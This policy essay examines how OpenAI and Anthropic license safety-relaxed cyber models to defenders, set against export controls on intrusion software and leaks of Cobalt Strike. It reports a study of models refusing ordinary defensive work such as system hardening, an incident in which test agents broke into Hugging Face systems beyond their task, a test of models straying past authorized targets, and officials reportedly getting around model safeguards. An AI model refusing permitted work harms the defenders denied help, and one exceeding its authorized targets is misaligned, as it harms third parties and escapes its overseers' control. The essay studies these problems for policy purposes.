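# Licensing Safety-Relaxed AI Models to Cyber Defenders

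## What is a safety-relaxed cyber model, and who can get one?

A safety-relaxed cyber model is a version of an AI model that refuses or blocks fewer hacking-related requests than the version its developer offers to the public. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each run an access program, through which security teams and researchers apply for such versions and the company decides who gets them. The applicants are mostly defenders, people who test, repair and guard computer systems, and much of their work can look like crime. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a client's network, with the client's consent, to find weak points before an attacker does. The job often calls for an exploit, meaning code or a method that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. Security people call this kind of work dual-use because an intruder needs the same exploit.

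Permission to use a relaxed model rests mainly on contracts and company policy, but it works like a license. The holder, or licensee, may do something the general public may not, under certain conditions and for as long as the issuer agrees.

### The same words from a tester and an intruder

An AI model receives the text of a request but very little information about the person who sent it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to fix the flaws and a thief with a copy of someone else's code would both send that request. If the AI developer has only the text to go on, it can't refuse the thief without also refusing some programmers.

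*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI models refuse to help defenders. Its 2,390 examples all come from defenders at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a sanctioned event where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, all released in 2024 (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B), refused 12.2% of requests overall, counting flat denials, deflections and answers too generic to use. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least often, at 6.6%.

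The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, which means taking apart hostile software to study it, and 43.8% of requests for system hardening, which means locking down a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. The hardening figure is surprising because hardening is among the most purely defensive kinds of security work. The models refused no requests for log analysis, which means reading system records for signs of trouble.

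These rates are too high. The researchers counted refusals with a program that searched for stock phrases, and when three of them labeled 200 responses by hand, they marked 35% as refusals where the program had marked half. The other figures can't be scaled down by the same ratio, because the program flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so those 200 almost certainly weren't a typical sample. Most of the refused requests also contained none of the listed words. Working back from the published rates, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one, and roughly 250 of the 291 refusals came without one. Campbell and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion using classifiers trained to predict refusals, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each request's meaning scored 0.827, while one that used only the listed words and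 any claims of authorization scored 0.572. The models were reacting to how close a request came to harmful material, and hacking vocabulary was one of many signs of that.

Three models from 2024 are a weak guide to refusal rates in late 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's public models carry conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work".

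In the competition data, models refused more often when defenders explained their role. They refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side in an exercise), against 11.6% of requests without one. When the researchers had those requests rewritten without the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models refused half of the requests that had both a listed word and a claim of authorization.

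Campbell and colleagues treat this as a failure, and for the students it was one. But attackers also say that they are security researchers, as the paper points out. A model that relaxed its restrictions whenever somebody typed "I am authorized" would relax them for anybody. The simplest argument for an access program is that reading the text more carefully can't establish who sent it, so somebody has to check the claim before the conversation starts and attach the result to the account.

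### Two ways to relax a model

Two mechanisms can prevent a hacking request from getting an answer. The first is model-level refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. The second is a system-level safeguard, a separate filter, usually a classifier, that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes suspicious ones. A developer can loosen either. The developer can narrow the filter for individual customers without changing the model. Reducing model-level refusals takes further training and produces a new model, with its own name and list of approved users.

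OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to two requests at different levels of access. The first is for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. In the ordinary product, either a filter flags the chat or GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For users with trusted access, OpenAI reduces refusals triggered by its classifiers, and GPT-5.5 writes a vulnerable test server, an exploit and instructions. The second request is to run the attack against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declines this even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive, builds the attack workflow and tries it on a local test service.

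The layers are not fully separate. The same GPT-5.5 that could refuse to write the exploit in the ordinary product wrote it for the approved user, so trusted access seems to change more than an outer filter. Still, loosening the safeguards allowed work on a test copy, while an attack on a live target required a retrained model.

A later OpenAI test gives a rough idea of how much each method contributes. In August 2026 the company split Daybreak, its access program, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards around general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds models retrained for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model responded to a set of advanced requests built by OpenAI, including requests to bypass logins, gain higher privileges on a machine, and chain several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose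 model of the time, responded to 1.5% of them, and to 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber responded to 57.3%, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95.0%.

Removing the filter added half a percentage point, and retraining the model added another 93. The filter was nearly redundant on requests like these because the model would have refused them anyway.

OpenAI's test used requests from the advanced end of security work, which is what Red is for. It left out the tasks Daybreak Blue is for, such as malware analysis and checking that a patch works, so the results don't show how useful Blue is for them. OpenAI did not say how many requests it used or report any check on the quality of the answers, so a broken exploit may well count the same as a working one. The score also doesn't reward a model for refusing attackers, so a model that answered everybody would get 100%.

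The retrained model reliably refused approved users less often, but OpenAI's own results on its capability are mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the ExploitGym benchmark, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits. It did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. On a harder exploit benchmark with a limit of 300 steps, the general model under Daybreak Blue did better.

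OpenAI wrote in its August announcement that Blue access "removes those guardrails", but in a help article on Daybreak it tells Blue users that "most existing safeguards and usage policies continue to apply". The second description is safer to rely on. The Hacker News (2026) repeated both versions in the same report, calling the guardrails "built-in" and then quoting OpenAI on their removal.

Anthropic relaxes its models mainly by changing their filters. According to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2, which anybody can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users can buy, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The safeguards lower Fable's score on a benchmark of scientific research tasks by less than a point (74.6% against 75.3%). Anthropic gives only the Mythos score on the two cybersecurity benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards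 reduce Fable's hacking ability.

Licensing depends more on checking who holds the account when the model has been retrained than when only its filter has been loosened. If a thief gets into an account with a loosened filter, the model itself is still trained to refuse the worst requests. Retraining removes much of that second barrier.

### How the programs grew in 2026

OpenAI launched a pilot named Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026. Users who verified their identity could use its ordinary models for potentially high-risk security work, and teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. In April the company added more tiers and the first retrained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes how OpenAI planned to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, because it doesn't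 think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria and automated identity checks to determine who qualified.

Anthropic, by contrast, started with a small group of organizations that secure the world's most critical software. In April it gave them Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the aim as giving defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, puts the original membership at about 50. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company held back a general release because neither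 it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had robust enough safeguards. Anthropic first tried to address this with Fable 5, a public Mythos-class model that blocked dual-use security work.

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a more modest scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. The program had a single level of access. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided what Anthropic's filters blocked into two groups, a distinction that is still useful. Exploit development and the building of offensive tools counted as high-risk dual use, and approved defenders could have those blocks lifted. Writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk counted as prohibited use because they have little or no defensive purpose, and they stayed blocked even for approved defenders.

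Over the summer both companies also began to let more customers benefit from their models without giving them direct access. In June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), OpenAI began to let selected security vendors build its trusted-access model into products for their own customers. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model, and that a user who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk. A company that just wants its own code checked may not need a license if it can use a product like this.

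OpenAI grades its models' dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity, then gave its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, the top rating of Critical. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports the same rating for the retrained version of Astra, released on November 5.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber, more than earlier relaxed models, to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorized. This training followed an incident in July, when agents running in OpenAI's test environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. With the incident in mind, the company built a test that gives a model a hard assignment and surrounds it with poorly protected services that it has no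 permission to attack. Without any safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went beyond its authorized targets in 5.51% of graded runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. With those instructions, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

That result concerns an honest user whose model strays from the authorized target. A license also has to deal with a dishonest user who names somebody else's network as the authorized target, and the result provides little evidence about that case.

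### The tiers as of December 2026

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged its two schemes into one program with three tiers. According to the first version of *Cyber Verification Program*, the Anthropic help article that set out the new rules, members of Project Glasswing moved into the highest tier, Specialized Access, without a new review for current models. The table combines the later version of that article with OpenAI's current help article. In the table, "red teaming" means imitating a real attacker to test an organization's defenses.

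| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Cap on users | What stays banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's access covers that person only | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent |
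| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, building exploits and offensive tools | Organizations only | 75 | Same bans as Defense Access |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure for testing, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations only | 25 | Same bans as Defense Access |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, sorting reported flaws, checking patches | Organizations and individual adults | None stated | Malicious or unauthorized activity, resale or sharing of access |
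| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, building and validating exploits, controlled vulnerability research | Organizations only, with rare exceptions | None stated | Same bans as Daybreak Blue |

The main division between access tiers is nearly the same at both companies. Individuals can get the lower tier, which covers analyzing attacks. Carrying out an attack, even with permission, requires the higher tier, which is limited to organizations that can provide more evidence about themselves. Neither company lets a licensee offer its access to outside customers without separate approval.

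Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems by attacking them, once they have shown what work they can't do under Red Team Access. Anthropic's examples of such systems are flight operating systems, power grids and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Running one of these systems isn't enough to qualify, so a power company's security staff would normally belong in Defense Access. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

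Anthropic caps the number of people in an organization who can have relaxed access, and the organization may add only members of the team it named in its application. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts toward the cap. If an organization exceeds its cap on that platform, all its workspaces lose the relaxed access until it is back within the limit. A cap like this probably limits how many people could leak or misuse the access more than it limits how much work they can do with it, since one person can direct many AI agents.

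The programs differ more sharply in which models each tier covers. Every Anthropic tier, including the one for individuals, covers the company's strongest models, up to Mythos 5.2, and the tiers differ in how far they relax the safeguards. OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models get reduced refusals. Its help article lists reduced refusals under Daybreak Blue for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, unless the user belongs to an organization that also holds Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have no such exception, and their refusals are reduced only when Red is approved and switched on for the request.

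An independent researcher approved by Anthropic therefore gets its top model with safeguards loosened for defensive work, while one approved by OpenAI gets looser refusals only on models a step or more behind the newest. OpenAI gives no reason for this restriction in the article. Astra's Critical rating is the natural explanation, but the restriction also covers GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, so the rating may not be the only reason. When GPT-6 Cyber launched, Riley reported that OpenAI was extending early access to Astra, through Daybreak Blue, to more organizations and to individual researchers. Going by the current rules, most of them can use Astra only with its ordinary safeguards on.

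OpenAI has two named tiers but in practice three levels of access, because Red is now divided. Every organization in Red may use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. At launch, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a select group and planned to extend it to the rest of the tier over the following weeks. The company also created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

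After approval, someone usually still has to turn the access on before the model behaves differently. At OpenAI, an administrator must switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and in Codex, the company's coding tool, the user must then turn on a setting that is off by default. At Anthropic, an administrator usually has to assign the tier to a role or a workspace, although it switches on automatically for individual and small-team plans. The license also changes only the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's program, for instance, leaves those on biology unchanged.

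Google has made at least one move in the same direction. In September, it launched Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, as Riley notes. Early access doesn't necessarily come with looser refusals, so a model that defenders get early may still refuse to write an exploit.

### The four parts of a license

Whichever company issues it, a license of this kind has four working parts: vetting, monitoring, end-use checks and revocation.

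The lab vets applicants before approving them, checking who they are, what work they do and how well they protect their accounts. An individual applying to Anthropic shows a government identity document, while a red team has to provide much more documentation. Vetting covers the applicant only at the time of the application, so the lab can't use it to predict what an employee will do with the access six months later or who might steal the password.

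Monitoring means watching how customers use the model after they are approved. It normally requires the lab to keep their prompts and outputs for a time, which conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the lab keeps neither. Both companies have had to work out exceptions for customers who insist on zero data retention. Even with complete records, a lab may be unable to tell whether a customer is attacking a client's server or a stranger's.

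End-use checks address that gap by establishing whether the approved user is working for the approved purpose and on targets whose owner has agreed. They also cover diversion, which is when a user passes the access, or what the model produces, to somebody the lab never approved. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their licensees to authorized work, but finding out whether a particular test had the owner's consent is much harder than writing that rule.

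Revocation is the withdrawal of some or all of a licensee's access. These models run on computers that the lab or its cloud partners control, so the lab can refuse further requests, but it cannot take back an exploit that the licensee has already saved. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies.

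## What did export controls on intrusion software achieve?

Governments were licensing hacking tools through export controls years before AI developers began licensing them. An export control is a law that requires sellers to get official permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate such controls, added hacking software to its control lists. The first US attempt to implement this would have required licenses for much ordinary defensive work. The second, which took effect in 2022, exempted most of that work.

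### What the 2013 entries control

The Wassenaar Arrangement had 41 members in 2015. Members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each country then writes the lists into its own law and issues its own licenses, and no member can veto another's exports.

France and the United Kingdom proposed the 2013 entries. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) says human rights concerns motivated the proposals. European companies were then selling governments ready-made systems for spying on phones and computers, and some of those governments used them against journalists and dissidents.

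The entries rely on a two-part definition of "intrusion software". First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Second, it must either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside. Many exploits for modern systems fit this definition because they have to get past a countermeasure to work.

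Intrusion software itself needs no license. The export control entries cover the equipment and software that generate, deliver or operate it, and the "technology" (technical information, such as designs and instructions) for developing it. In a typical spyware sale, the control applies to the console that an officer uses to pick a target and read the stolen messages, but not to the code that ends up on the target's phone.

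Controlling the console rather than the code on the phone makes sense if the aim is to license companies that sell surveillance systems. The seller has to deliver the console, whereas the code soon reaches many other people, including victims and the researchers who study it. If the controls had covered the code, a victim who emailed a sample to an antivirus company abroad might have needed a license.

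### How the 2015 draft caught ordinary research

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers these controls, published its draft rule in May 2015. Suppose an American researcher had found a new flaw in a German company's product and written an exploit to prove it. The exploit was intrusion software, which the draft did not control, so the researcher could send it freely. An explanation of how to build the exploit could be controlled, because BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) includes in the controlled technology proprietary research into the weaknesses of computers and networked devices and into ways of exploiting them.

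The researcher would therefore have needed a license to send the explanation to Germany, since the draft required one for every destination except Canada. Showing it to a foreign colleague in the same American office could also have required one, because US law treats that as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. The law firm Alston & Bird (2015) warned that companies might need licenses to work with their affiliates in the closest US allies.

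BIS also proposed to remove nearly all the usual license exceptions. An applicant would have had to describe the item's functions in a letter and, if BIS asked, hand over source code. BIS planned to deny applications by default for any item with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the product's maker doesn't yet know about. A researcher who wants to report a newly found flaw usually has a zero-day.

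US export rules don't apply to published information. The researcher needed a license to warn the German company privately, but not to post the whole explanation online, where criminals could read it too.

BIS wrote in the draft that "the impact of this rule is unknown to BIS" and asked for comments. It received almost 300. According to the summary in the final rule (Federal Register, 2022), many commenters thought the entries were too broad and described the intended targets badly, that licensing would burden legitimate transactions, and that the control on technology could cripple security research. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the language "overbroad, vague" and complained that BIS's attempts to clarify it had fixed neither problem.

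The United States dropped the draft and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members published three main changes:

- The entries for equipment and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, which is narrower than the old wording about operating it or communicating with it.
- The control on technology no longer applies to information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
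- The software entry excludes products that provide only basic updates and upgrades.

The second change helped researchers most. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The American researcher can now send the German company a full explanation without a license.

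Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. Two researchers who swap detailed exploit-building notes out of general interest don't qualify if neither is involved in the repair. Commenters asked BIS to widen the definitions. It declined, arguing that many of the activities they were worried about, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming vulnerable products, weren't controlled anyway.

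The second US version, BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), drew 12 comments. This suggests that the exemptions had dealt with the worst problems, though some people may also have grown tired of arguing after six years. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision.

### License Exception ACE as a decision procedure

With the new controls came License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. It allows most exports of controlled hacking tools without an application. The exporter works through the conditions itself, and BIS publishes a flowchart for the purpose. Following the current text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the online edition of US federal regulations, the steps are roughly these:

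1. **Item.** Is it a "cybersecurity item", such as a tool specially designed to generate, deliver or control intrusion software, or technology for developing such software? If it isn't, the exporter doesn't need ACE, though other export rules may apply.
2. **Destination.** ACE is unavailable for the embargoed countries in Country Groups E:1 and E:2.
3. **End user.** ACE is generally unavailable for governments in Country Group D, a larger set of countries of concern, and for people acting on their behalf. Private users in two parts of that group, D:1 and D:5, can receive intrusion tools only if they are banks, insurers, civilian health institutions or subsidiaries of US companies, or if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. China is in D:5.
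4. **Knowledge.** ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator.

An exporter that fails one of the last three steps can look for another exception or apply for a license.

A US security firm doesn't need License Exception ACE to send a foreign incident-response team an exploit so that the team can reproduce an attack. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirms that the entries don't control exploits, including unpublished ones. If the firm also sends a tool that delivers exploits and controls the machines they break into, whether it needs a license depends on the recipient and the purpose.

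| Recipient | Purpose | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A German company's response team | Any authorized security work | Yes |
| Germany's national response team | Any authorized security work | Yes |
| Taiwan's national response team | Responding to an incident | Yes, under a special exception |
| Taiwan's national response team | General use | No |
| A private Chinese manufacturer's response team | Responding to an incident | Yes |
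| The same manufacturer's response team | General improvement of its security | No |
| China's national response team | Responding to an incident | No |
| Any of these teams | Breaking into systems without permission, as the firm has reason to know | No |

ACE makes narrow exceptions for national response teams, police and courts in Group D countries that are also in A:6. These were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan when BIS wrote the 2021 rule. The exception for response teams doesn't extend to China, so a US firm can't use ACE to send China's national team a controlled tool. The firm may still send the team technical information needed to fix a flaw, because the exemption for technology also applies to governments.

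ACE is harder to apply to mixed audiences. In one of BIS's examples, an American incident responder plans to train the security staff of a corporate partner in a D:1 country. The staff qualify under ACE, but the partner has also invited a few government officials, who may bring consultants, so the trainer needs a license. A commenter objected that having to check for government ties would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug hunters. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement.

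The worked example also assumes that the tool doesn't use encryption. Penetration-testing tools typically do, which puts them under older encryption controls with a separate license exception. An exporter could therefore avoid the fourth step by adding encryption to a tool and using that exception. BIS closed this gap in May 2022 by copying the condition about unauthorized use into the encryption exception.

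BIS's figures suggest licensing now affects a minority of trade. BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020 in the broader product categories that existed before the rule. Of these, 120 (about 12%) went to D:1 or D:5 countries and would require an application. Those categories include many products other than hacking tools, so this is only a rough guide. BIS put the yearly cost of compliance at $2,520. One commenter called that a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied a better number.

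AI labs could borrow a good deal from ACE, which separates low-risk recipients from high-risk ones, allows for urgent repair work, and withholds permission from anyone with reason to expect an unauthorized attack. The last provision is the weak point because it depends on what the exporter knows at the time of export. After that, the exporter may never learn how the tool is used unless a government visit to the buyer reveals something. A lab that hosts its own model can keep monitoring how it is used, so it has less excuse for relying on what the customer said at the start.

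### The European catch-all

The European Union adopted the Wassenaar list too, and in 2021 it added a broader rule for surveillance products that aren't on any list. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821 applies to "cyber-surveillance items", meaning dual-use products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data and communications. An exporter needs authorization if a national authority has told it that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such an intention, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorization.

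A catch-all like this keeps up with new products better than a list. But it works only if the authority knows about the buyer or the seller reports its own customer. A seller that checks its customers less closely will also find less to report, even though the regulation expects due diligence.

The EU and US conditions on use also differ. The US condition concerns the owner's permission, so a police force that hacks a suspect's phone fails it, even with a warrant. The EU condition concerns repression and abuse, so the same operation may pass. The US condition suits an AI access program better, because a penetration tester's work is legitimate only if the target's owner has agreed to it. The EU condition would miss a private criminal whose aim is to rob a company rather than repress people.

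### Hacking Team and the spyware trade

The best-known use of these controls against a spyware company was in Italy. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments a system for taking over phones and computers. In February 2014 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified 21 governments as suspected users, several of which had poor human rights records. Italy still gave the company a global authorization in 2015, which let it export to a long list of countries without applying for each sale.

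In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files, which exposed its customers, including Sudan. Italy withdrew the company's global export authorization at the end of March 2016. The company could still sell within the EU and apply for individual licenses to sell elsewhere.

The withdrawal only moved Hacking Team to a stricter licensing tier, and it came almost nine months after the leak. Outside researchers and a thief had produced most of the public evidence. The licensing authority either had not found out who the customers were or had not objected to them. Hacking Team's business survived. A new owner merged it into Memento Labs in 2019, and in October 2025 the security firm Kaspersky linked Memento's newer spyware to attacks in Russia and Belarus.

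Other European licensing decisions look similarly permissive. In 2017 the Dutch outlet De Correspondent and its partners found that EU countries had granted 317 licenses for surveillance exports and refused 14. Those numbers include equipment other than intrusion tools, and companies may not have applied for sales they expected a government to block. In December 2022, after the new EU regulation had taken effect, the New York Times reported that Greece had licensed the export of Predator, another spyware product, to Madagascar.

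Meanwhile the trade spread widely. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot, in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023), found that at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies, had bought commercial spyware or phone-forensics technology between 2011 and 2023. Firms based in Israel or connected to it had supplied 56 of the 74. Israel isn't a Wassenaar member, but it applies the Wassenaar lists in its own law, and its defense ministry licensed the exports of NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware.

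The controls may still have had an effect. The count starts before the 2013 entries, and we can't know how many sales would have gone through without the controls. A proper estimate would need records of refused and abandoned deals, which governments rarely publish, and I know of no study that provides one.

The cases show that some of the damaging sales were licensed. A licensing system restricts sales only when the issuer is willing to refuse licenses, and governments had reasons to grant them, since the exporters were domestic companies and some of the buyers were allies. An AI lab that earns money from its licensees has a similar conflict of interest.

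In November 2021 the United States tried a different method by putting NSO Group on its Entity List, which restricts American companies from supplying the firms on it. Listing a spyware maker targets its suppliers, so it works even when the maker's own government is willing to license the sales.

### Does using a hosted model count as an export?

A customer abroad who uses a relaxed model sends prompts and gets answers, while the model itself normally stays on the lab's or a cloud provider's servers. That use probably isn't an export under the ordinary US rules. In 2022, BIS considered a closely similar case, in which a tester runs penetration-testing software from an American server against a foreign client's systems, and concluded that no export takes place. It also noted that its regulations don't control services.

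An exploit written by a model would not be export-controlled, but a model could also write a complete tool for delivering exploits, or detailed instructions for developing them. Sending either to a user abroad could be an export of a controlled item, and the parties would then have to work out whether the license exception ACE applies. BIS's guidance predates these models and doesn't settle whether the lab or the user would be the exporter.

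Moving a copy of the model abroad also raises the question of whether the model itself is controlled software, which includes programs specially designed or modified for the "generation" of intrusion software. A general-purpose model doesn't easily fit that wording, but a model retrained to write exploits comes closer. The regulations had a separate export classification for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from January 2025. BIS announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule containing it, and formally removed the classification in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

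In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to both hosted models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the order forced a shutdown after officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, described the controls as an "unprecedented" step in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

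The order also affected American customers. Two weeks later, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported a partial release to American firms. On July 1, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the department had agreed to lift the controls. A foreign licensee therefore can't safely assume that hosted access is exempt from export controls, but a short-lived order about two models doesn't establish a general rule that every foreign prompt is an export.

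EU law is less clear about customers who use a model remotely. Its definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to somebody outside the Union. A download plainly qualifies, but a customer who only sends prompts never receives a copy of the model, and the regulation doesn't specify whether such remote use counts as making the software available. As in the United States, a controlled tool or set of instructions in the model's answer could itself be an export. The catch-all for surveillance items is unlikely to cover a general security model, because such a model isn't specially designed for covert surveillance of people.

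Under a newer US rule, the government can license remote use without calling it an export. Since November 19, 2026, a company has needed a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. BIS (2026) said it wanted to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements".

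The license covers the chips, but whether the company needs one depends on who will use them remotely. Checking the ultimate parent company also stops a Chinese company from avoiding the rule by renting through a subsidiary in another country. An AI lab could use the same test to decide whether an applicant is eligible.

The chip rule would be a poor substitute for a license on the model itself. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies only above a threshold of computing power equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. One customer could do serious damage with a relaxed model using far less computing power. A government that wanted to license such use would need a different trigger, such as a lab turning on relaxed access for a foreign account.

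## What happened when penetration-testing tools were sold only to approved buyers?

Some makers of penetration-testing tools vet every customer, domestic and foreign, but criminals have still obtained their products. Cobalt Strike is the best-documented case. Two newer tools, Brute Ratel and Shellter Elite, leaked in different ways and with different results.

### What Cobalt Strike does and who may buy it

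Cobalt Strike simulates an attacker who has already got into a network, so the user first needs another way in, such as a phishing email. A small program called Beacon then runs on the target's computer and carries out commands sent through a "team server" that the user controls. Through Beacon the user can examine the machine, copy data, install more software and move on to other computers. Red teams do this to find out whether the client's defenders notice, while ransomware gangs do it to reach enough machines to halt the victim's operations.

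Fortra acquired Cobalt Strike from its original developer, Strategic Cyber. Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing* lists prices starting at $3,540 per user for a year. Fortra says it screens every order and trial request for warning signs and considers the buyer's location and whether the buyer has a plausible use for the tool. It checks foreign buyers against US lists of prohibited parties, reports every export to the government, and makes some customers sign a statement of permitted uses. The Commerce Department classifies Cobalt Strike under the older encryption controls.

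Asking whether a buyer has a plausible use for the tool can catch an impostor who would pass an identity check. Strategic Cyber once received a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department. The company had no concerns about the department's identity or location, but it refused because it couldn't see why a small force would need Cobalt Strike. It then received an oddly written follow-up from "Minolta Copier". The address matched a model of networked printer, and the company phoned the police to tell them that somebody had probably hacked their printer.

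Approved customers download a copy and run it on their own machines, so the remaining controls have to be built into the copy. One of the two controls described in Fortra's *License Authorization Files* is a customer number that Cobalt Strike embeds in the Beacon files it generates. An investigator who finds such a file on a hacked computer could in principle trace it to a license, but only the vendor can match numbers to names, and Strategic Cyber's policy was to disclose customer records only through valid legal process.

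The other control is an authorization file with an expiry date. Cobalt Strike won't start once the file has expired, and a server already running shuts down after a 14-day grace period. But the program contacts its vendor, Fortra, only for updates, so Fortra can't see whose network a customer is attacking and apparently can't stop a misused copy before the file expires.

### Cracked copies, leaked copies and a paid intermediary

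Most of the abuse that Microsoft and the police describe involved cracked copies, altered to run without a valid license. Britain's National Crime Agency says criminals have been downloading pirated versions from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s. The supply grew in November 2020, when the source code of version 4.0 appeared on GitHub, according to Thomas's *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground*.

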